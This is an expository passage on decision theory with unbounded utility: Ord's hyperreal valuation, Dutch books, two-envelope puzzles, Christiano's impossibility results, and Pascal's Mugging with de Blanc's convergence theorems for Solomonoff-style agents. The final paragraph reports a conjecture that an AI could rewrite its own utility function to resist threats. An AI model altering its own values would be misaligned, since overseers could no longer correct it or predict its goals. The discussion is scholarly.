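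The running totals of some sums keep switching between positive and negative. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … they are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, so it isn't clear whether the sum should count as positive or negative. The hyperreals settle such cases with an ultrafilter, a rule that divides all sets of positions in a sequence into those that count and those that don't. If the set of odd positions counts, the sum is ω/2 + ½, and if the set of even positions counts, it is −ω/2. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one, and choosing between them is arbitrary. Ord therefore treats a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter.

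The choice of ultrafilter can even determine whether the Petrograd game ranks above or below the St. Petersburg game. Petrograd's prizes of 3, 5, 9 and 17 each enter Ord's calculation one step later than the corresponding St. Petersburg prizes. When the calculation includes payoffs up to 8, the St. Petersburg total is 3 and the Petrograd total is only 2.75. One step later, Petrograd's total is higher, at 3.875 to 3. It is lower again at 16, 32 and every later power of two, so an ultrafilter that contains the set of powers of two ranks Petrograd as the worse game.

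Ord recognises that the method has problems when every prize shifts or doubles, and suggests adding up the results by probability instead, from the worst to the best. The Petrograd game is then worth almost exactly one unit more than the St. Petersburg game, whichever ultrafilter one uses and whether or not the two games share a coin. Ord has so far only sketched this improved version.

Ord's theory also conflicts with continuity. A St. Petersburg ticket is better than $1 and worse than heaven, so continuity requires that some ordinary probability of heaven, with $1 otherwise, be exactly as good as the ticket. In Ord's theory, any such gamble is better than the ticket, and only an infinitesimal chance of heaven could match it. The ticket is also worth more than any prize it could pay, which Ord counts as a real disadvantage.

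Ord thinks these drawbacks are acceptable because the usual alternative, a ceiling on utility, also changes how an agent values finite outcomes. With a ceiling, extra happy lives can't all add the same amount of value. If agents can rank gambles of infinite value, the difficulty of ranking them is no longer a reason to accept a ceiling. But this doesn't answer someone who accepts a ceiling because it follows from the continuity axiom, since Ord is willing to give up that axiom.

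### What the agent does with the ranking

Under Hájek's objection, the Wager couldn't guide action because every option tied with it. Arithmetic in which half an infinite value is less than the whole breaks the tie in the Wager's favour. For any ordinary positive p, pω is greater than both (p/2)ω and every finite number, so wagering for God beats both the coin toss and any amount of earthly happiness.

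Ord says that the hyperreal theory is fanatical in this sense. He suspects that any remedy lies in limiting what morality demands, so that people are sometimes permitted to choose the worse option. That wouldn't help an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Better arithmetic also helps the stranger who sells eternal bliss for $100, because paying and refusing no longer have the same expected value. If bliss is worth ω and the agent thinks paying raises the probability of bliss by 10⁻²⁰, then paying gains 10⁻²⁰ω, which is worth more than any sum of money. The agent should pay, and keep paying for every further improvement in its chances, however slight.

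The same applies to the choice between a beer and a walk. If the walk passes a church and is very slightly more likely to lead to belief, the agent should take the walk, however much it would enjoy the beer. Ordinary pleasures can decide the choice only if the two options' chances of salvation are equal or differ by an infinitesimal.

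## How unbounded utility can lead to a certain loss, 1998 to 2022

The stranger who sells eternal bliss needs a customer who thinks some outcome is infinitely good, but someone who sells St. Petersburg tickets can offer only finite prizes if the customer's utility is unbounded.

### Always wanting the other ticket

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes two envelopes, A and B, each containing the prize from a separate St. Petersburg game. Suppose the prizes are in utils and an agent owns envelope A. The agent opens A and finds a finite amount, say 16 utils. Envelope B is still sealed and has infinite expected utility, so the agent will give up 10 utils to swap. It would do the same whatever finite amount it found in A.

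Before opening A, the agent could have foreseen that it was bound to end up with B minus 10 utils, which is a worse gamble than A because A and B are equally good. If the seller keeps offering new envelopes, the agent will open each one, find the result disappointing and give up another 10 utils to swap it. After 100 swaps, it will have one sealed envelope and will have lost 1,000 utils.

This is a predictable worsening, but it doesn't always lead to a loss. An agent that finds 16 in A and pays 10 for B still gains if B contains 32 or more, which happens one time in 16.

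Lin's wasted $50 trip to swap tickets, by contrast, was a certain loss. Foresight would have prevented it, but in Russell and Isaacs's second story, foresight causes the loss. Lin owns ticket A, and this time the owner of ticket B is coming to Lin. If they meet, Lin will first learn what A has won and can then swap it for B at a cost of $100. Lin knows that any result will look disappointing and lead to a swap. Since B minus $100 is a worse gamble than A minus $50, Lin pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Meeting the owner and refusing to swap would have cost nothing, but Lin can't count on refusing.

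Chalmers designed the envelope example to explain an older puzzle, the two-envelope paradox. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 5x/4, so you should swap whatever x is. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. The other envelope can have a higher expected value for every x only if the amounts have an infinite average, so with a finite average even the argument for the first swap fails.

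*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example with two lottery tickets, A and B. One is worth 2ⁿ dollars and the other is worth twice as much, and either is equally likely to be the better one. The number n is 0 with probability ¼, and each further whole number is three quarters as likely as the one before. If A is worth $1, B must be worth $2. If A is worth any larger amount x, B is worth 2x with probability 3/7 and x/2 with probability 4/7, for an average of 8x/7. So whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Someone who owns A and reasons in this way will pay a cent to swap it for B and another cent to swap back, ending up with the original ticket and two cents less.

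Chalmers blames the step from "I would prefer B whatever A turned out to be worth" to "I prefer B". This dominance reasoning isn't valid in general when expected values are infinite. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) also lists an invalid decision rule among the faults in such arguments, along with formal mistakes such as equivocation and ignoring uncertainty about the unit of measurement.

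An agent that doesn't take this step can keep ticket A and save two cents, but it can still lose if it learns what a ticket is worth. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine two friends who share their winnings and sit in separate rooms. One learns the value of A and can pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The other learns the value of B and can pay a cent for the reverse. Each friend faces a bet with a finite expected gain of at least 27 cents after the fee. If both accept, the bets cancel out and the friends together lose the two cents they paid in fees.

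### A Dutch book made of coin tosses

The tickets have infinite expected value from the start, but a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss without them, using bets that each have only three possible results.

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Bet k takes effect only if heads has not come up before toss k. The agent then loses 2ᵏ − 1 utils if toss k lands heads and wins 2ᵏ if it lands tails. The agent loses 1 or wins 2 on the first bet, loses 3 or wins 4 on the second, and loses 7 or wins 8 on the third.

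The chance that bet k takes effect is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. If it does, its expected utility is

½ × 2ᵏ − ½ × (2ᵏ − 1) = ½

Its expected utility in advance is therefore ½ × 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 1/2ᵏ. This is positive for every k, so the agent accepts every bet.

Suppose the first heads comes on toss n. The agent has won all the earlier bets, for a total of 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 2, and now loses 2ⁿ − 1, so it ends up 1 util worse off whatever n is.

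| First heads on toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | void | void | void | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 | void | void | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +4 | −7 | void | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | +4 | +8 | −15 | −1 |

The agent escapes only if the coin never lands heads, which has probability 0.

Any finite number of these bets is a good deal. With the first ten, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of winning 2,046 utils and otherwise loses 1, for an expected gain of 1,023/1,024. Each further bet roughly doubles the jackpot and halves the chance of winning it, and the expected gain moves closer to 1. But if the agent accepts every bet, there is no last toss to survive, so there is no jackpot to win. The whole set is worth −1, even though the expected values of the separate bets add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

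A ceiling on utility stops the series. Suppose the agent's utility can never rise more than 1,000 utils above its starting level. After winning eight bets, the agent is 510 utils up. The ninth bet would offer an even chance of winning 512 or losing 511, but the agent could gain at most 490 more, so it should refuse. The eight bets it accepted still gave it a real chance of a profit. A comment on the LessWrong essay *Trust in Bayes* explains more generally that, with infinitely many bets, the expected value of the total can differ from the sum of the expected values, but the two are equal if utilities are bounded.

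The philosopher Vann McGee published a stricter version in 1999 under the title "An Airtight Dutch Book". As Arntzenius and colleagues retell it, the coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the bets overlap:

- Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes.
- Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses $10 if the first tails comes on toss 2, and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3.

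The series continues in the same way. From bet 2 onwards, losing is twice as likely as winning, but the prize is more than twice the stake, so each bet is favourable. When tails comes up, one bet wins and the next loses a dollar more than that bet won. If tails never comes up, which has probability 0, McGee's victim still loses a dollar on bet 1.

In a comment on LessWrong, Krishnaswami says that McGee's theorem assumes that the agent's utility is unbounded and that the agent gives positive probability to infinitely many possible states of the world. The prizes could be lives saved instead of money, for anyone who thinks that each extra life saved adds as much value as the last. Krishnaswami concludes that the harm done to many people can't simply be added up, because with enough people the total would exceed any bound.

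### What unbounded utility conflicts with

These preferences look odd even without infinitely many bets. Under a principle Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, prospect A is better than prospect B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. An agent with unbounded utility ranks the St. Petersburg game above any prize it could pay, so by this principle the game would have to be better than itself. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it absurd to prefer a wager to each of its payoffs if one values wagers only for what they pay. According to Beckstead and Thomas, Peter Hammond used similar dominance principles in 1998 to rule out unbounded utility.

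Decision theorists usually assume that two gambles with the same prizes and the same probabilities are equally good. As Russell and Isaacs report, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that this assumption also conflicts with unbounded utility, given a few more assumptions that look modest.

Linked tickets show how such a conflict can arise. Let Z be an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket. A separate coin toss decides which of two other tickets, X and Y, pays 2 utils and which pays double whatever Z pays. X and Y then each pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, exactly like Z. But together they always pay 2 utils more than two copies of Z. If Z pays 8, for example, X and Y pay a total of 18 and two copies of Z pay 16. An agent that treats all these tickets as interchangeable could trade X for one copy of Z and Y for another,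 and would lose 2 utils for certain. To avoid this, it must either rank some of the tickets above others or let a ticket's value depend on which other tickets the agent holds.

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's troubles to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends Savage's sure-thing principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers. Savage's principle says that if an agent would prefer B to A if some event happened, and also if it didn't, the agent should prefer B to A now. Given any particular result for ticket A, Lin prefers B, and given any particular result for ticket B, Lin prefers A. Lin can't satisfy the extended principle, because it would require preferring each ticket to the other.

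They argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's principle support the extended one just as well. Someone who follows ordinary expected utility theory in finite cases never has a reason to pay to avoid information, but Lin does. Lin also has to reject good advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's values has seen the result of ticket B and may say only whether Lin should swap. The friend will advise against swapping whatever the result, yet Lin would rather commit now to swapping for B plus $100 than follow that advice.

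For agents that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, Russell and Isaacs show exactly which preferences satisfy the principle. The agent must obey the usual rule for finite mixtures, and can't have an endless series of gambles that are each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from the same baseline. This rules out utility that is finite but unbounded, but not infinite utility. For example, their character Maggie considers going to the aquarium infinitely better than going to the park. She always prefers the higher chance of going to the aquarium, and considers her chance of going to the park only to break ties, yet she never has Lin's problems.

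By the same reasoning, someone could rank salvation above every earthly good, and cap the value of earthly goods, without violating the principle. A person who gives up unbounded utility to avoid Lin's losses may therefore still accept Pascal's Wager. But prophets could not exploit that person by endlessly outbidding one another, because the theorem also rules out an endless series of prizes that are each infinitely better than the last.

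### A gamble better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can rank every pair of gambles. The simplest proof uses three assumptions:

1. The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
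3. If every part of a gamble is replaced with something better, the whole gamble gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble's prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Replace each prize with a fair coin toss between 0 and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement. For instance, an even chance of 3 is better than a certain 1. But the new gamble also pays 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on. It is identical to the original, so the agent would have to prefer the gamble to itself.

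If losses are also unbounded, Christiano can replace the third assumption with one that is harder to deny: a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome must itself be better than that outcome, and a mixture of gambles that are all worse must be worse. Suppose the payoffs are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If the agent groups the first payoff with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than nothing, so the whole gamble is too. If it takes the first payoff alone and groups the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is better than nothing, so the same gamble is better than nothing. The Pasadena game's value also depended on how its terms were arranged, but here the agent only has to judge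 each part and never has to add up an infinite series.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, but adds that people can't simply reject a fact about their own preferences. Someone who keeps unbounded utility may have to stop basing decisions on probabilities. Several commenters prefer to deny that an agent must rank every infinite mixture of gambles. An agent could, for example, consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano replies that this is harder than it sounds, because if a person might face any of infinitely many decisions in life, the parents who shaped their character already faced a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

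### Can anyone collect the money?

Nobody could carry out the coin-toss scheme in practice. The agent would have to accept infinitely many bets, and stopping after any finite number would leave it with a good deal. The bookmaker would also need unlimited money. A bookmaker with 2³⁰ dollars, or about $1.07 billion, can cover only the first 29 bets. The customer then has about one chance in 537 million of taking nearly all of it, and otherwise loses $1. The customer's expected gain is just under $1, so the deal favours a customer who values every dollar equally. The customer needs only $1 to play, because earlier winnings cover the rest of any loss.

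These objections are weaker against the ticket schemes. Lin makes only one or two choices, though there are infinitely many possible results. The tickets require someone who can pay any prize, but an agent that merely thinks such a person might exist already faces a gamble of infinite expected utility. Without a bookmaker the agent may never lose money, but its preferences still conflict with the principles above.

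Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility differently, arguing that a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't show that anyone is irrational. In their main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

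Eve's problem arises because infinitely many choices that are each good can be disastrous together. It doesn't depend on probability, or on unbounded utility, since there is only one apple. If she has to choose all the pieces at once, she is choosing among sets of pieces, and the full set is terrible. There is no best set, since she could always add one more piece to any finite set, but taking a million pieces is better than taking none. Similarly, an agent offered McGee's bets should accept some finite number of them and shouldn't infer that all of them together are favourable because each one is.

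A ceiling on each person's utility doesn't remove the oddity either. Arntzenius and colleagues split McGee's bets among infinitely many people, so that from bet 2 onwards each person risks $1 to win a little over $2. Each person's bet is favourable and the stakes are small, yet the bookmaker is certain to make $1. Infinite groups can produce money from nowhere even without gambling. If friends are numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each friend n from friend 1 onwards gives $n to friend n − 1, everyone ends up $1 richer.

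When Eve must decide about one piece at a time, she needs to be able to bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, she would stay in the Garden. An ordinary resolution won't help, because after a million pieces she will have just as good a reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is sure her present choice has no effect on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They say that rational people who can't bind themselves may be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had even one chance in ten million of giving in at each later piece, independently each time, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

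Russell and Isaacs reply that neither part of this defence protects Lin in particular. Eve can't be blamed for failing to choose the best set, because every finite set has a better one. Lin, by contrast, could have stayed at home, and no other plan was sure to do better. The point about binding does apply to Lin, but it doesn't depend on infinity, so it would also excuse the victims of finite schemes.

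### The price of giving up unbounded utility

McGee thought it "altogether unreasonable" to demand that utility have a ceiling. If a ceiling applies to a person's whole future, there must be some date so distant that they should give up a thousand years of perfect happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. This assumes the chocolate adds the same utility however happy the person's future will be. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter quotes a blunter answer to McGee's Dutch book: "The utility function is not up for grabs." On this view, a person who wants life without limit should look for a decision theory that fits this desire instead of giving it up.

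Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on how the value of chocolate compares with the value of happiness. Their Methuselah would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the chance was of enough extra years. This preference seems coherent, but if every finite lifespan has finite value, it requires unbounded utility.

Methuselah would stake any finite lifespan on a suitable St. Petersburg game with years of life as prizes. If the game then gave him 10,000 years, he would give up some of them to play again. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preference reasonable and the Snickers trade strange, and admit that they don't know what to think.

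## Pascal's Mugging, 2007 to 2009

Schemes that are certain to drain an agent with unbounded utility require infinitely many bets or a gamble with infinitely many prizes. In October 2007 Yudkowsky described a simpler danger, a single threat with a finite number of victims. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the agent hands over five dollars. The Matrix is the simulated world of the 1999 film, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is a number too large to write out in digits.

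Most people would dismiss such a threat. Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if it had to calculate the threat's probability by a strict rule.

### A rule that favours short programs

The rule is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program that generates the reasoner's observations. Before any evidence arrives, a hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 110-bit hypothesis starts 1,024 times less probable than a 100-bit one. As evidence arrives, the reasoner discards the programs that conflict with it and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. No computer can do the full calculation, so Yudkowsky imagined an AI that approximates it.

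This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It measures simplicity by the length of the program and ignores its running time and memory use. A program that simulates one person needs only a few more bits to simulate a trillion people, because it can repeat the same instructions. The number of lives at stake can therefore grow enormously while the prior probability hardly falls.

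Yudkowsky used computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation to show how extreme this can get. One arrow means raising to a power, and each additional arrow repeats the previous operation.

| Expression | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3), or 3²⁷ | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | A tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
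| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | See below |

The number 3↑↑↑↑3 belongs to a series of towers of threes in which the value of each tower is the height of the next. The first tower is a single 3, the second is 3↑↑3, the third is 3↑↑↑3, and tower number 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑↑3. The known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write out even the third tower in decimal digits, yet a short program can define any of them.

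The stranger's story is more complicated than it sounds, because it requires a universe outside ours that can run programs of any finite size and a way for the stranger to communicate with it. Suppose that describing all this takes a million bits. The prior probability is then about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by that probability removes only about 301,000 of them. If the reasoner still finds the threat too improbable to matter, the stranger can add an arrow, which might lengthen the description by another ten bits.

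Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that each death is as bad as the last. Some readers doubted this, and one suggestion was to count identical lives as one, since 3↑↑↑↑3 people could not all be different. Nick Tarleton, a commenter, replied that the stranger could threaten "3^^^^3 units of disutility" directly (the carets stand for the arrows). An agent can then dismiss the threat as too small only if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

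Yudkowsky would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid the mugger, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack.

### When no action has an expected utility

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem in 2006 with several people, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc showed that the expected utilities of a reasoner of this kind can fail to converge even if nobody threatens it.

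De Blanc's agent faces a box that takes in a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one, k. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule for the box that fits the results so far.
2. A computer can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities. A weight of 2⁻ⁱ for the i-th program on a list would meet this condition.
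3. The agent's utility for the box's output is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer can calculate.

Given these assumptions, the sum that should give the expected utility of trying k never settles on a finite value.

The proof uses a function B, where B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs returns when run on the input k. No computer can calculate B for every j, because some of the programs never stop and no general method can identify them all. De Blanc proves that B exceeds every computable function for infinitely many values of j.

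For each j, some possible box fits all the agent's evidence and responds to k with an output worth at least B(j) utils, as a gain or a loss. A computer can write this box's program from the program that produced B(j), so by the second assumption, the box's probability is at least 1/q(j) for some computable function q. Since B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, infinitely many terms in the sum are at least 1 util in size, and the sum can't converge.

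A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum. De Blanc concludes that, for these priors, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Someone had to offer the St. Petersburg game, but here the agent's own list of hypotheses has the same effect. For every possible action, such as going for a walk, the list includes a program in which the action saves a vast number of lives and another in which it ends them. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between paying the stranger and refusing, or between any other two actions.

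De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. When utility is unbounded, the result covers agents like AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an AI that uses a Solomonoff-type prior. If only gains are unbounded, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If losses are unbounded too, it is always undefined.

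This second proof assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc calls this assumption questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. An agent that cares about the world directly might escape the theorem, depending on its utility function. Other possible remedies are to consider fewer hypotheses or to use a utility function that no computer can calculate, but de Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

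Even a bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which adapts AIXI to general utility functions, describes an agent that should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, taking the action at step t might be worth 1 − 1/t, and never taking it worth 0. The paper therefore requires a kind of continuity, meaning roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough.

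### Bostrom's unarmed mugger

Bostrom retold the problem in 2009 as a dialogue in a dark alley, without computer programs or up-arrow notation. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will bring back twice its value the next day. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times its value.

The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value of the wallet, which would be a good deal at those odds. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he might put the chance of getting 100 livres back at 1 in 1,000, but he thinks getting 20,000 livres is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

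So the mugger stops offering money. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", with magical powers to provide any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

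Pascal values his wallet at 1 util, so at those odds a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be just enough to match it. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils. Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected net gain of 99 utils.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to fix his credence before he hears what the mugger is promising and not change it afterwards. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal lowered his credence as the sum went up. With magic, he gives the same credence to every possible promise, so the mugger can choose a number large enough to outweigh it. Pascal should have kept his wallet if hearing "1,000 quadrillion" had lowered his credence at least a hundredfold, to one in 1,000 quadrillion or less.

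The philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this step in a reply published the same year. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that he found it extremely implausible that the probability of payment could be independent of the amount. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 forum post, illustrates the point with a card trick. Someone might put the chance of the mugger keeping any promise at 1 in 10³⁰, but if he promises only to do an easy card trick, the chance that he'll manage it is more like 80 per cent, so the figure for "any promise" is a poor guide to a particular one.

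The post defends Pascal. He finds it hard to believe that the mugger has magic at all. If the mugger does have it, providing a quadrillion days may be no harder than providing a thousand, so Pascal has no obvious reason to doubt the larger promise more. Pascal's figures fit this reasoning because they imply a one-in-ten chance that a mugger with magical powers would keep any promise. But the size of the promise could be evidence of fraud, because a swindler who has just heard Pascal's odds would choose such a number.

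Pascal could also refuse to give any odds until he hears the offer. He does this in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), a sequel to the dialogue, where he compares the mugger's question to a contest to name the higher number, which the person who goes second always wins. The mugger replies that an agent who won't state a probability here needs a reason that doesn't also apply to everything else. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* offers the reason that no probability could cover every promise, because a promise might concern a mathematical statement that nobody can ever settle. This isn't convincing, because people can have credences about unsettled mathematics, and the mugger could agree to promise only happy days.

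Refusing to answer wouldn't help Yudkowsky's AI, because nobody asks for its credence in advance. The stranger names the number of victims first, and the AI then works out the probability, but its rule doesn't lower the probability enough to offset the number of victims.

### What the finite version adds to the Wager

The mugger's offer avoids the objections to infinite utility that Pascal's Wager faces. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has begun to doubt infinite values, and the mugger assures him that the offer involves none.

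The objection that every action has the same expected utility as wagering also fails here. Pascal's expected surplus is 99 utils if he hands over his wallet but only 49.5 if he tosses a coin to decide, so handing it over is better. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* leaves infinite utilities out of a similar story for this reason.

Unlike the Wager, however, the mugger's offer doesn't work on everyone with a positive credence in the payoff. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion days works only on people who think the chance of getting them is better than one in 1,000 quadrillion, so the mugger wants to know Pascal's credence first.

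The mugger's offer is also easier to make than an offer to play the St. Petersburg game. Hiller and Hasan point out that the owner of the game needs a coin and some evidence of being able to pay, while the mugger only needs to speak. Their mugger adds that he doesn't even need to speak, since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly offering such a deal.

That remark suggests a reply similar to the many-gods objection. Another stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, and Yudkowsky's stranger might kill the victims only if the agent pays. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger draws attention to one remote possibility but not to its opposite. Once Pascal notices that the two are equally likely and equally valuable, he can ignore both and keep his wallet without giving up expected utility theory.

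Yudkowsky had already considered this defence and doubted that it worked for finite stakes, because there is no reason for the probabilities an AI calculates to be exactly equal. For the defence to work against Bostrom's offer, the chances of getting the promised days by paying and by refusing must match to within one in 1,000 quadrillion. If the mugger promises more, they must match even more closely.

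The mugger's word might make refusing more likely than paying to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, because people keep their promises more often than chance would predict. But Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. If Yudkowsky's AI thought paying was slightly more likely to kill that many people, it would refuse, but only for that reason, so a remote possibility would still determine its decision.

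### Threats, offers and reputations

The stranger makes a threat in Yudkowsky's version and an offer in Bostrom's. The arithmetic is the same, but the difference matters to an agent that can decide in advance how to respond.

| | Yudkowsky's threat | Bostrom's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 | A wallet worth 1 util |
| Stakes | 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths | 1,000 quadrillion happy days |
| Where the credence comes from | The length of the shortest program | Pascal's estimate before he hears the offer |
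| What the agent would prefer | That the stranger had never come | That the stranger comes, by its own arithmetic |

People usually make threats to get something, and they gain nothing by threatening an agent known never to give in. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* therefore suggests that an agent should commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This policy protects against the threat but not against Bostrom's offer, because Pascal expects that trade to benefit both him and the mugger.

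Even against threats, the policy isn't obviously right for a strict expected-utility maximiser. It works on strangers who want money and would go elsewhere if they didn't expect it. But some stranger might have real powers and carry out the threat regardless, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a minute chance of this counts heavily against refusing. Tarleton noticed that paying might carry an equally large risk, because an agent that pays every fraud would be less able to respond to a real threat. So the agent has to compare tiny probabilities again to decide whether to adopt the policy.

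Threats are also hard to tell apart from other kinds of bargaining. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two people who will get $100 if they can agree how to split it, one of whom refuses to accept less than $80. This looks close to blackmail, but a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95 is also refusing to deal on other terms.

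A rule against giving in to blackmail wouldn't cover a mugger who offers a rescue instead of making a threat. Kaczmarek's mugger asks for pocket change in return for a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension, and he doesn't claim to be the cause of the danger.

An agent that accepts such offers will soon get more of them. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls the scheme a money pump because the mugger can repeat it until the agent has nothing left. It isn't strictly a money pump, because the agent might be paid, but the difference is slight. If Pascal met 10,000 muggers, each with an independent one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being honest, and gave each a wallet worth 1 util, the chance that any would pay would be about one in a trillion. Yet he would calculate an expected net gain of 990,000 utils. Each wallet might matter more to him as he grew poorer, but the muggers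 could easily promise more to make up for it.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) is another sequel, in which Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on expected-utility maximisers with unbounded utility. Pascal is delighted, because more muggers mean more expected utility. Arnauld urges him to make a plan before he meets the next one, but planning doesn't help. Pascal can already work out how much he would trust a mugger of any given appearance. If an offer will seem worth accepting when he hears it, a plan to accept it also has the higher expected utility now, so binding himself to the best plan would only commit him to paying.

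Arnauld has more success when he asks Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell which is which. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The next mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 utils. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 utils, and he should plan to refuse it. But if he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the offer worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal should therefore turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Larger errors would justify more caution, but never enough to rule out every offer.

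A mugger needn't appeal to magic. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, has one who points to humanity's long-term future instead.

### Could an agent make itself immune?

Miller and colleagues conjecture that an advanced AI might deal with the problem by rewriting its own utility function. They imagine an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. A stranger threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources, and a credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat might be enough to make it comply. The AI could protect itself by changing what it values so that complying no longer maximises its utility.

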